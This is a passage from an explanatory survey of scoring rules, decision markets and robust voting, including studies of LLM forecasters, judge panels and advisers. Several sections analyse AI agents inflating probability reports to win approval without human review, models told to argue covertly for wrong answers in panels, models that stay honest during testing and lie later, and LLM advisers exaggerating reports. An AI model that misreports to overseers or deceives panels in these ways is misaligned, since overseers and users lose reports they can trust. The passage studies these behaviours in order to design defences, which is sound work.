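Even if a platform uses a proper scoring rule for each question, the way it combines the scores can give forecasters bad incentives. If it ranks people by their average squared error, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the exact probability. If it adds up how much each person beats the average forecaster, people gain by copying the group's average on questions they know nothing about. Any ranking also discourages forecasters from sharing information, and one top-ten forecaster on Metaculus admitted to commenting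 less for this reason.

### Training and ranking AI forecasters

Developers can use a proper scoring rule to train an AI system as well as to test it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an open language model on 7,076 questions about real events with known outcomes. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training made answers more likely if they scored above the average of the eight. Unlike in a winner-take-all contest, the size of the difference between an answer's score and the average mattered, not its rank. Turtel and colleagues left out the common step of dividing these differences by the spread of the scores, because it could weaken the link between reward and honest probabilities.

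They repeated the training with five proper scoring rules and tested the results on 965 new questions. The quadratic rule and a logarithmic rule both reduced the average squared error from 0.186 to 0.165. The logarithmic rule also reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 11 percentage points to 4. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% reduced that gap only to 10 points.

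In theory, honest reporting is the best strategy under all five rules, but the rules differ in which errors they penalise most heavily, and this can affect what a model learns from limited training. Most of the comparisons used only one training run per rule, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Ranking AI forecasters on a leaderboard brings back the incentives of a contest. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many questions may depend on one event, such as a presidential election. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and the result settles every question on a test. A model that honestly reports 50% for every question has an average squared error of 0.25. A model that treats one candidate's victory as certain has an error of 0 if that candidate wins and 1 if the other does. Its expected error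 is 0.5, twice the honest model's, but it has a 50% chance of ranking above the honest model.

This can happen even if an AI system isn't trying to win. If developers test many models and keep the one with the best score, they may select one that gambled and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble in this way, because the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem on language-model leaderboards, where the winner's score tends to overstate its true performance because luck helped it win.

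*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) presents a leaderboard that compares AI forecasts with prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. AI systems must commit to their forecasts before seeing their competitors' forecasts. The leaderboard measures how much lower each system's squared error is than the market's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 forecasts are needed to detect a true advantage of 0.02 with 80% probability, and about 1,400 to detect an advantage of 0.01.

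Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts have the best expected score but not necessarily the best chance of ranking first. Suppose a market correctly gives a 50% probability on each of seven independent questions. A system that copies the market never beats it, but one that always forecasts 65%, with no extra information, beats it 23% of the time. Over 350 such questions, the second system's chance of beating the market falls to about 0.2%.

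More questions do not help if they all depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, so that no single event affects all the results.

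## Can payment keep an expert honest who cares about the decision?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting honestly, but many experts also care what people do with their forecasts. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who must hold a ceremony in the town park or in a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the probability of rain, and he is related to the hall's owner.

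### Charging the expert for the decision

Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony indoors if the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more. She rewards the forecaster with the quadratic score, and a ceremony in the hall is worth 0.05 to him on the same scale. If he believes the chance of rain is 40%, reporting 50% lowers his expected score by 0.1², or 0.01, but gains him 0.05. He will exaggerate whenever he thinks the chance of rain is between about 28% (0.5 − √0.05) and 50%, because the loss in expected score is then less than 0.05.

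Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which subtracts from the score whatever the expert gains from the decision. If the mayor chooses the hall, she deducts 0.05. The forecaster's total gain, from the payment and the decision together, is then simply his score, so he does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal only if it has this form:

payment = proper score − expert's gain from the decision taken.

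The mayor doesn't have to reveal her 50% threshold. She can promise to deduct the value of whichever decision she takes, so the forecaster has no reason to guess what it will be.

The forecaster might still refuse to take part, for example if he expects the mayor to choose the hall anyway. To prevent this, she must ensure he never expects to end up with less than his favourite decision would give him. This can cost her as much as the difference between his best and worst outcomes, though only if their interests directly conflict. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts whose interests are close to the decision maker's, whose stakes are small compared with hers, or who must forecast as part of their job.

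Consulting several experts who have a stake in the decision is more expensive than consulting one. In one common kind of forecasting market, each forecaster pays the previous one's score, so the organiser pays only the last forecaster. That payment may not be enough to make experts with a stake in the decision take part, and the subsidy they require generally grows in proportion to their number.

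### When the mayor has to estimate the stake

Suppose the mayor knows only that each decision's worth to the forecaster lies within a range of width δ, and she picks an estimate in that range to deduct from his payment. Boutilier proves that the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if she chooses every estimate the same way, such as by always taking the midpoint.

Under the quadratic rule, misreporting by d costs the forecaster d², so with midpoint estimates he will not distort his forecast by more than √δ. If δ is 0.01, the forecast is off by at most 10 percentage points. That can change the decision only if the true probability is close to the mayor's threshold, where she is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall. She can reduce the distortion further by scaling up the payments, and quadrupling them halves the maximum distortion.

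The payer also has to know how the forecaster feels about risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who can earn up to 100 under the quadratic rule and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer it. Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments when the payer knows the analyst's degree of risk aversion. Rules that work for every degree of risk aversion can reveal only which outcome the analyst thinks is more likely, except when the analyst reports complete certainty.

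### Forecasts that nobody tests

The mayor will find out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, but a company that chooses between solar and wind power will learn only how its chosen investment performs. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each action and the organiser cancels bets on the actions not taken. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this design gives experts a reason to lie even if they don't care which action the organiser takes.

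*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a market that pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because her solar forecast is never tested. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and she earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

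Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every action always has some chance of being chosen. If the company never chose wind after a certain set of forecasts, two experts who disagreed only about wind would expect the same payment as each other for any given report. The same report would be best for both, so at least one would have no reason to be honest.

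The remedy is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company chooses the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. In the example, an honest expert is paid for her solar correction 5% of the time, but at 20 times the normal rate, so she still earns 2/9 on average. If she lies about wind, she earns the same for solar but expects to lose 0.32 on wind, so she does worse than if she had said nothing. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the less likely ones count for more.

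The company must therefore sometimes take an action that it expects to be worse. In the example, choosing solar 5% of the time lowers the chance of a profit by only a third of a percentage point. But choosing at random would be unacceptable if one of the options were to release a dangerous drug. The company could limit that option to one case in a million, but it would then have to multiply the score by a million whenever it chose it. It also has to resist the temptation to ignore the random draw once it has heard the forecasts.

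Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker who consults a single expert can avoid randomising by asking only for a recommendation and rewarding the expert according to the result. An expert who receives a share of the profit, for instance, will recommend the more profitable investment if she has no other interest in the choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead proposes scoring forecasts of something related that the decision maker can observe whatever the decision. The energy company might ask for forecasts of next year's wind speeds and hours of sunshine. It could then always choose the option that looks better, but the quality of its choice would depend on how well the weather predicts profits.

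### Raising the bar for approval

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an overseer who, unlike Boutilier's mayor, cannot charge the forecaster for the decision. An AI agent seeks permission to carry out an action without human review. It knows the probability p that the action will succeed and reports a probability r. Its training rewards accurate reports under a proper scoring rule, but it also gains from approval. The overseer does not control the score and can choose only which reports to approve.

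With a quadratic score, the agent chooses r to maximise

v × (chance of approval) − (r − p)²,

where v is the value of approval in units of accuracy. Suppose the overseer gains from approving the action if its chance of success is above 0.6, and v is 0.04. If she approves every report of at least 0.6, the agent is willing to exaggerate by up to √0.04, or 0.2. She will then approve actions with a chance of success as low as 0.4.

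She can prevent this by raising the threshold to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. At a true probability of 0.6, reaching the new threshold costs the agent exactly as much as approval is worth to it. Below 0.6, reaching it costs more, so the agent reports honestly and the overseer refuses. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the agent inflates its report to 0.8, and above 0.8 it reports honestly.

| True chance of success | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.8 |
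|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | reports 0.30, refused | reports 0.30, refused |
| 0.50 | reports 0.60, approved | reports 0.50, refused |
| 0.70 | reports 0.70, approved | reports 0.80, approved |
| 0.90 | reports 0.90, approved | reports 0.90, approved |

With the higher threshold, the overseer approves the same requests she would if she could see the true probabilities. This holds for any mix of good and bad requests, so she does not need to know the proportions.

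An overseer who chooses the best approval rule cannot also have honest reports. With the score fixed, the agent is always honest only if its report does not affect its chance of approval. If the chance of approval rose in a straight line with the report, almost every report would be too high by the same amount, and the overseer could subtract it. But such a rule is poor at separating good requests from bad ones. If the chance of approval equalled the report, an agent with a true probability of 0.5 would report 0.52 and get approval 52% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule is never a straight line, so it gives the agent a reason to misreport.

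One condition of the method is that the value of approval, v, must not exceed the largest penalty the score can impose for exaggeration. With a quadratic score, v can be at most (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If v were 0.25, even an agent with a true probability of 0.5 would be willing to claim certainty. The overseer could then approve 64% of reports of certainty and reject all other reports, which would reduce the value of claiming certainty to 0.16. This would again exclude every action with a chance below 0.6, but it would also reject 36% of the good ones.

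The right threshold also depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic score and the same values of 0.6 and 0.04, it is 0.731. An overseer who used 0.8 would wrongly refuse agents with true probabilities between 0.6 and about 0.68, because exaggerating to 0.8 would cost them too much.

Anyone else who relies on the reports may be misled. A report of 0.8 could come from an agent with any true probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and no correction can recover the original number. An overseer who only approves or refuses doesn't need that number, but Lovén and Tarkoma point out that a clinician would need it if they used a reported risk score to decide which patients to see first. Charging the agent 0.04 for approval, as Boutilier's rule would, restores honest reports but does not improve the approvals. Imposing the charge may also be impossible, because an AI agent has no money and its developers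 may already have fixed its rewards.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The expert can also influence the outcome directly. If people expect high inflation, for example, they may buy goods early and push prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the true probability move from p to

αr + (1 − α)p

after a forecast of r, where α measures how far the outcome follows the forecast. Forecasters generally score better on events that are easier to predict, so they gain by pushing the probability away from 50%. Chan proves that no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal in this model unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

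Under the quadratic rule, an expert who believes p does best to report

p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α),

as long as α is below one half and the result lies between 0 and 1. If p is 0.7 and α is 0.25, the expert reports 0.8, which raises the true probability to 0.725. If α is one half or more, the expert claims certainty.

The distortion can also go the other way. A forecast that a candidate is almost certain to win may lead her supporters to stay at home, making the result closer. In Chan's version of this case, experts report probabilities closer to 50% than the ones they believe. A user who does not know how people will react to a forecast therefore cannot tell which way to correct it.

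Chan considers audits as a remedy. An expected penalty that grows with the square of the misreport adds a positive number to the denominator of the formula above. Adding 2 in the example reduces the report from 0.8 to 0.733, but no finite penalty removes the distortion completely, because the expected penalty for a very small misreport is almost zero. Combining audits with flat pay makes honesty optimal, since the expert can then only lose by misreporting. But the auditors need some idea of the true probability to recognise a misreport, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm.

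### Honest votes without an observed outcome

All these schemes require the decision maker to eventually observe something she can compare with the forecast. A department that hires a professor may not know for years whether it chose well, and if it rejects a candidate, it may never know whether that was a mistake. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, design a vote for such cases that needs neither payments nor an observed outcome.

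After interviewing the candidate, each member answers two questions. The first asks whether the member

- wants to accept her whatever colleagues think
- wants to reject her whatever colleagues think
- is more inclined to accept her than before the interview
- is more inclined to reject her than before the interview.

Members who choose one of the last two answers then predict what share of the department will choose the first or third. The scheme counts each committed supporter's prediction as 0% and each committed opponent's as 100%. If neither committed group has a majority, the department hires the candidate when the actual share of favourable answers is above the median prediction.

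Suppose 20% of members are committed supporters of a candidate, 20% are committed opponents, and 60% want to hire her only if she is good. Good and bad candidates are equally common, and 90% of interviews with good candidates go well, but so do 60% of interviews with bad ones. Uncommitted members will predict that 67% of answers will be favourable if their own interview went well, and 60% if it went badly. In a large department, the actual share is about 74% if she is good and 56% if she is bad. A simple majority vote would hire her in both cases, while hiring her only if the actual share exceeds the median prediction gives the right answer in both.

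The comparison works because members don't know how good the candidate is, so they predict a share between what they would expect for a good candidate and what they would expect for a bad one. The scheme builds on an earlier method by Drazen Prelec and colleagues, which selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. That method does not account for members who want a particular result.

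In a large department, uncommitted members have almost no reason to lie, because honest answers nearly always give them the decision they want. Committed supporters cannot gain by lying either, because the scheme already counts them as favourable and assigns them the prediction that helps the candidate most. Likewise, it counts committed opponents as unfavourable and assigns them the prediction that hurts the candidate most. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that honesty is an approximate equilibrium even if members can form coalitions, and that the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

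The scheme requires everyone to know how many members belong to each group. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that, without this knowledge, no scheme can protect this strongly against lying and still reliably choose what the majority would want if it knew the truth. They also assume that all uncommitted members want to hire good candidates and reject bad ones. If some wanted the reverse, the department would be in the same position as Deng and colleagues' landlords and tenants.

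### Knowing the stake and outweighing it

Payments can keep an expert honest, or at least predictable, only if the payer knows how much the expert cares about the decision. In the approval example, the threshold of 0.8 is right only if approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. If approval is worth 0.09, the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.3, and the overseer will approve actions with a chance of success as low as 0.5. If it is worth only 0.01, the overseer will refuse good actions with a chance of success between 0.6 and 0.7.

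The payer must also be able to offer a reward large enough to compete with the expert's stake. In the same example, if approval were worth $1 million to a human applicant, sorting applicants perfectly would require a score that paid at least $6.25 million more for a perfect forecast than for a completely wrong one. The group might be unable to offer enough to keep an expert honest if the expert could gain a fortune from a bad decision or wanted the group to fail regardless of the payment.

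A decision maker who doesn't know the expert's stake in the decision can't rely on asking, because the expert may lie about the stake as well as the forecast. Boutilier reports preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that no payment scheme can generally get the expert to report both honestly if the decision maker then chooses what is best for herself.

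## How much harm can biased or hostile members do under simple and weighted majority?

If a group cannot pay a member enough to be honest, it has to rely on its voting rule to limit the harm that member does. When honest members are only slightly better than chance, even a small hostile minority can make a simple majority vote choose the wrong option. Log-odds weights protect a group well against hostile members who have little weight, but poorly against a hostile expert, whose vote has a large weight.

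### The limit for simple majority

Suppose a share s of a large group always votes for the wrong option, and the other members are each independently right with probability p. The average share of right votes is then (1 − s)p, and in a large group the actual share is very close to that. The majority is therefore almost certainly right if

(1 − s)p > 1/2, or equivalently s < 1 − 1/(2p),

and almost certainly wrong if (1 − s)p is below 1/2. When honest members have a competence of 0.6, the hostile share must stay below 1/6. At a competence of 0.9 the limit is 4/9, and even if honest members never made mistakes it would be only 1/2. The threshold that Deng and colleagues found for a majority facing a minority with opposed preferences is the same when signals are equally reliable in both states.

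For smaller groups, Magureanu and Usher (2024), in *Consensus learning*, give the exact probability that the majority is right. If c of n members are honest and n is odd, it is the sum of

C(c, b) × p^b × (1 − p)^(c − b)

over every b from (n + 1)/2 to c, where C(c, b) is the number of ways to choose b members out of c. The table gives approximate results for a competence of 0.6.

| Members | None hostile | About 10% hostile | About 20% hostile |
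|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 98% | 81% | 34% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 8% |

Adding members in the same proportions helps when the hostile share is below 1/6 and hurts when it is above.

Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, express the limit as the margin g by which honest members' probability of being right must exceed 1/2. This margin must be greater than s/(2(1 − s)), which is about 0.06 when 10% of members are hostile and 0.21 when 30% are. They ask whether a panel reproduces the verdict of a wider population, not whether it is right, but the arithmetic is the same. They also consider an opponent who can choose whom to corrupt. Such an opponent would target only members who would otherwise be right, so the limit falls to p − 1/2. At a competence of 0.6, that is 10% of members instead of 17%, and at 0.9 it is 40% instead of 44%.

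### When votes have different weights

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, write a weighted vote as a sum to which each member adds her weight w if she is right and from which she subtracts it if she is wrong. An honest member therefore adds w(2p − 1) on average, and a hostile member always subtracts w. If honest members judge independently and nobody has a large share of the weight, a large group is reliable when

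the honest members' sum of w(2p − 1) > the hostile members' total weight.

With equal weights, this is the same condition as before.

Consider a group of 100 with 40 experts of competence 0.9 and 60 weaker members of competence 0.6. With log-odds weights and no hostile members, the sum is

40 × 2.197 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.405 × 0.2 = 75.2.

An expert who becomes hostile stops adding 1.76 to the sum and starts subtracting 2.20, which lowers it by 3.96. A weaker member who becomes hostile lowers it by only 0.49. The table shows how many members of each kind can be hostile before the sum turns negative.

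| Rule | If only experts are hostile | If only weaker members are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 24 of 40 | 36 of 60 |
| Log-odds weights | 19 of 40 | all 60 |

### One hostile expert among five

The earlier group of five has two experts of competence 0.9 and three weaker members of competence 0.6. Suppose one of the experts always votes for the wrong option, and the group does not know it.

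Under the log-odds weights, the honest expert's vote cancels the hostile one's when the honest expert is right, and the three weaker members decide. When the honest expert is wrong, the two experts agree on the wrong option and outweigh everyone else. The group is right with probability

0.9 × 0.648 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.583.

Under simple majority, the group needs three right votes from its four honest members. If the honest expert is right, at least two of the weaker members must be right too. If the honest expert is wrong, all three must be right:

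0.9 × 0.648 + 0.1 × 0.216 = 0.605.

| Rule | Everyone honest | One weaker member hostile | One expert hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| That expert decides alone | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Simple majority | 87.7% | 74.5% | 60.5% |
| Log-odds weights | 92.7% | 87.5% | 58.3% |

When an expert is hostile, the weighted rule is no longer the best and does slightly worse than simple majority. The group would do better to ignore both experts, since a majority of the three weaker members is right 64.8% of the time. But the weights help a good deal when the hostile member is one of the weaker ones.

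### Concealment does the damage

If the group knew which expert always voted wrongly, it could reverse her vote, as the log-odds formula recommends, and always be right. She would presumably stop voting wrongly once she learned of this, but the group could then ignore her and follow the other expert, who is right 90% of the time. Her hostility therefore lowers the group's accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points if the group knows about it, compared with 34 if it doesn't.

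Knowing that one of the two experts always votes wrongly helps even if the group doesn't know which one. If the experts agree, they must both be wrong, so the group can choose the opposite. If they disagree, the weaker members decide. Under this rule, the group is right 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.648 = 68.3% of the time.

A hostile expert who knows the right answer to every question can hide by, for example, voting correctly on nine questions out of ten and wrongly on the tenth. Her record then looks the same as that of an honest expert with a competence of 0.9, but she chooses which questions she gets wrong.

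### Biases that cancel and biases that add up

A biased member who always votes for the same option is less harmful than a hostile one, because that option is sometimes right. The harm from several biased members depends on whether they favour the same option. Suppose that both options are equally likely to be right, and that 40 members of a group of 101 ignore the evidence while the other 61 vote honestly with a competence of 0.6.

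| What the 40 members do | How often simple majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each always votes for a favourite option, chosen independently at random | 89% |
| All always vote for the same option | 50% |
| All always vote for the wrong option | below 0.1% |

Independent biases mostly cancel out, so the group falls only 9 points short of the 98% it would achieve if everyone voted honestly. When the bias is shared, the group almost always chooses the favoured option.

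Honest members can also form a bloc by accident if they make the same mistakes. In an example from Häggström and colleagues, the quality of the evidence varies from case to case. All voters have the same probability of being right in a given case, and that probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 1. Each voter is right 55% of the time overall, but the majority is right less than 56% of the time, however many people vote. They prove that a weighted majority becomes reliable if each member is right more than half the time by some fixed margin and each vote is only weakly correlated with the group's decision. In a bloc that correlation is strong, because all its members are wrong together.

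Language models used as judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent judges a panel of k is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r is 0.39, so nine judges are worth only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that another panel of ten is worth 3.5 independent judges. Two of the judges it examined differed only in the random seed used in training, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A group that fills a panel with copies of one model is therefore close to giving that model several votes.

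### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

Sports officials often discard the highest and lowest scores in case some judges are biased or bribed. Guo and Kong (2024) prove in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that this can be the best possible method.

In Guo and Kong's model, n experts each report "yes" or "no", and k of them are hostile. The hostile experts know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can coordinate. The decision maker gives a probability that the answer is "yes", and her loss is the distance between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". She knows how many experts are hostile, but not which ones or how the honest experts' errors are correlated. Guo and Kong therefore judge each method of combining the reports by its regret, which is its average loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who knows the correlations and sees only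 the honest reports. They look for the method with the smallest worst-case regret.

The best method discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. If x experts say "yes", the result is

(x − k) / (n − 2k),

or 0 if x is at most k, and 1 if x is at least n − k. With ten experts, two of them hostile, and seven votes for "yes", the answer is 5/6. If the decision maker has to choose yes or no, she should follow one of the six remaining reports at random.

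Let e be the probability that a single honest expert is wrong, and s the hostile share. The regret is then

e(1 − s) / (1 − 2s).

The number of experts does not matter, because in the worst case the honest ones make the same errors. The following comparison shows the regret against that of a plain average when honest experts are right 90% of the time.

| Hostile share | Trimmed average | Plain average |
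|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The method is optimal only if the hostile share is small enough. When the two states are equally likely and honest experts are equally accurate in both, Guo and Kong's condition reduces to s ≤ 1 − 1/(2p), the same limit as for simple majority. At that limit the regret reaches 1/2, and beyond it the decision maker can do no better than always giving the same answer, whatever the experts say.

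Trimming protects against the worst case, and a group may not need it. Guo and Kong also tested their methods on 100 image classifiers and added hostile ones that always contradicted the honest majority. Simple majority and the random version of trimming were both right about 96% of the time. The honest classifiers were accurate enough for simple majority to work despite the hostile votes.

Guo and Kong's negative results concern experts who report probabilities. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. One honest expert knows which is true, and the others know only the odds, so they report 50%. A single hostile expert can claim to be certain of the opposite answer. The decision maker sees one report of 100%, one of 0% and many of 50% whichever answer is true, so she can do no better than 50% herself. Adding uninformed experts does not help. With m possible answers, m − 1 hostile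 experts are enough to make all the reports useless.

A more general theorem shows that, when the loss is the squared error, the regret is at most the square of the largest change that k reports could make to the ideal forecast. A few liars can therefore do great harm only if a few honest experts' reports could change that forecast greatly.

### Why no rule works once half the members are hostile

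A group that sees many votes from each member can sometimes tolerate more hostile members than simple majority can. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies voters who compare pairs of items to produce a group ranking. Honest voters sometimes make mistakes, especially when two items are close in quality. Hostile voters know the true quality of every item, the honest votes and the ranking method, and they can coordinate.

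Datar and colleagues show that a standard ranking method fails even if a small fixed share of voters is hostile. Their own method has voters compare each item with many others, and removes voters when too many of them stray far from the median in the same direction. An honest voter's random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, so voters who consistently push an item up or down stand out. With enough comparisons, the method gives a good ranking as long as the hostile share is below one half.

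They also prove that no method can reliably find the right ranking in every case once half the voters are hostile. For example, if ten members answer a long list of yes-or-no questions and five of them always contradict the other five, either five could be the honest ones. The reports are the same in both cases, so a rule that gives the right answers in one case gives the wrong answers in the other. If honest members make occasional mistakes, hostile members can imitate those too. A larger hostile share cannot make the problem easier, because the additional hostile members could pretend to be honest.

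This argument assumes that the group has only the reports to judge by. If it already knows the answers to a few of the questions, or has one member it can trust, it can tell which five are honest.

### Panels of language models with hostile members

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, tested panels of three language models that discussed whether claims were true. In some runs they told one or two of the models to argue covertly for the wrong answer. Simple majority was right 73.4% of the time with no hostile models, 57.3% with one and 36.9% with two. The hostile models still backed the right answer about a fifth of the time, which helps explain why the last figure is well above zero. If more than half of a panel always gives the same wrong answer, simple majority always chooses it (*The Consensus Trap*, 2026).

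Stan and Napoletano then used about 25 questions with known answers to estimate how reliable each model was, and weighted its votes by the log-odds that it was correct. A model that was usually wrong got a negative weight, so its vote counted for the opposite answer. A more detailed version also estimated how each model's errors depended on the true answer.

| Method | No hostile models | One | Two |
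|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Log-odds weights | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Weights based on each model's pattern of errors | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Reliability estimated without known answers | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |

With the more detailed weights, the panel did better with two hostile models than with none, because the votes of a model known to give false answers are highly informative. The last row shows the effect of the one-half limit. The method in that row rated models only by how well they agreed with one another, so it rated the two hostile models as the reliable ones. Reversing all its answers would have made it right about 82% of the time, but there was no way to tell from the votes alone that they should be reversed.

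The weights protect a panel only against models that are hostile during the test and stay hostile afterwards. A model that answers honestly during the test keeps the weight it earned when it starts to lie, at least until the panel tests it again. Moving the hostile role from one model to another also weakens the defence, because a model's record is then a poor guide to its next answer.

### How often do honest models abandon right answers?

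The vote-counting formulas assume that hostile members control only their own votes, but in a discussion they can also change other members' votes. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

Nilayam and colleagues had three models answer a question separately and then revise their answers over four more rounds, seeing the others' previous answers each time. They told hostile models to commit to a plausible wrong answer and defend it briefly. They then counted how often at least one honest model ended up wrong on a question that all the honest models had first answered correctly. In a panel with one hostile model, the right answer wins a majority vote only if both honest models choose it, so each of these reversals would prevent the panel from deciding correctly.

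| Honest models and questions | All three honest, same model | One copy hostile | One copy hostile, and one honest copy replaced by a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The hostile copy more than doubled the rate for Llama, even though there were two honest models to mislead instead of three. It made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 in mathematics, where it talked the honest models out of some right answers but also stopped them from needlessly changing others to wrong ones.

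Replacing one of the honest copies with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, lowered the rate in all three settings. This suggests that diversity protects a panel, but the new model is one of the two whose answers count towards the rate, so part of the improvement may be because it is better at these problems or harder to sway.

Diversity is also a risk if the added model is hostile. In a separate comparison, two Llama models were right on about 44% of the mathematics problems before discussion. After discussion, they were right on 71% when the third member was an honest gpt-oss-120b, 22% when it was a hostile gpt-oss-120b, and 42% when it was another honest Llama.

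The quality of the hostile model's arguments seemed to matter little. When Nilayam and colleagues varied its messages from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, honest GPT-4.1 models abandoned correct answers in 5% to 10% of cases, with no clear trend. But the problems had checkable answers, and the study tested each version of the attack on only 100 of them. A hostile expert might be much more persuasive on a question where nobody else can check the reasoning.

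A group can limit this influence by recording everyone's answer before the discussion starts. When Stan and Napoletano applied their log-odds weights only to the first answers, panels with two hostile models were right 93% of the time, compared with about 74% when they also counted the models' statements during the discussion. Magureanu and Usher prove a related result for groups whose honest members are all equally competent and right more than half the time. If members repeatedly poll a few others and adopt the majority answer, the group is never more accurate than a simple majority vote on the first answers, provided the hostile members are too few to sway a poll by themselves. But a panel that skips discussion also loses the benefits of discussion, which were 27 percentage points for the two Llama models with an honest partner.

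## Do today's AI advisers distort what they report?

The hostile models in the panels above argued for wrong answers because researchers told them to. Other researchers have given a single AI adviser a stake in a decision and let it choose what to report. The advisers distorted their reports in most of these experiments, but the harm depended heavily on what the user knew about the adviser and what the adviser was rewarded for.

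### Exaggerating by a known amount

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the expert's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a state between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message. The researchers used biases from 0 to 0.12 and collected 39,569 messages. They measured what share of the information about the state the messages conveyed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

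| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models therefore revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format. The models mostly reported the state plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 would report a state of 0.50 as 0.62. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

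Such an exaggeration is harmless to a receiver who knows the bias, because each state still produces a different report. She subtracts 0.12 and learns the state. If she thinks the adviser is unbiased, she chooses 0.62 and loses 0.12², or 0.0144. In general she loses the square of the difference between the true bias and the amount she subtracts, so she loses just as much if she subtracts 0.12 from an honest adviser's report. If she is wrong about the bias by more than about 0.29, she would do better to ignore the report and choose 0.5.

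Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, these four named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered a standard formula instead of working out the strategy. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash named the correct ones with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

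These results do not prove that the models are honest, because vagueness would not have benefited them. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from many messages what each one meant. With this receiver, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 if it always adds its bias and 0.050 if it uses the equilibrium's intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the adviser.

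### A fee for every task

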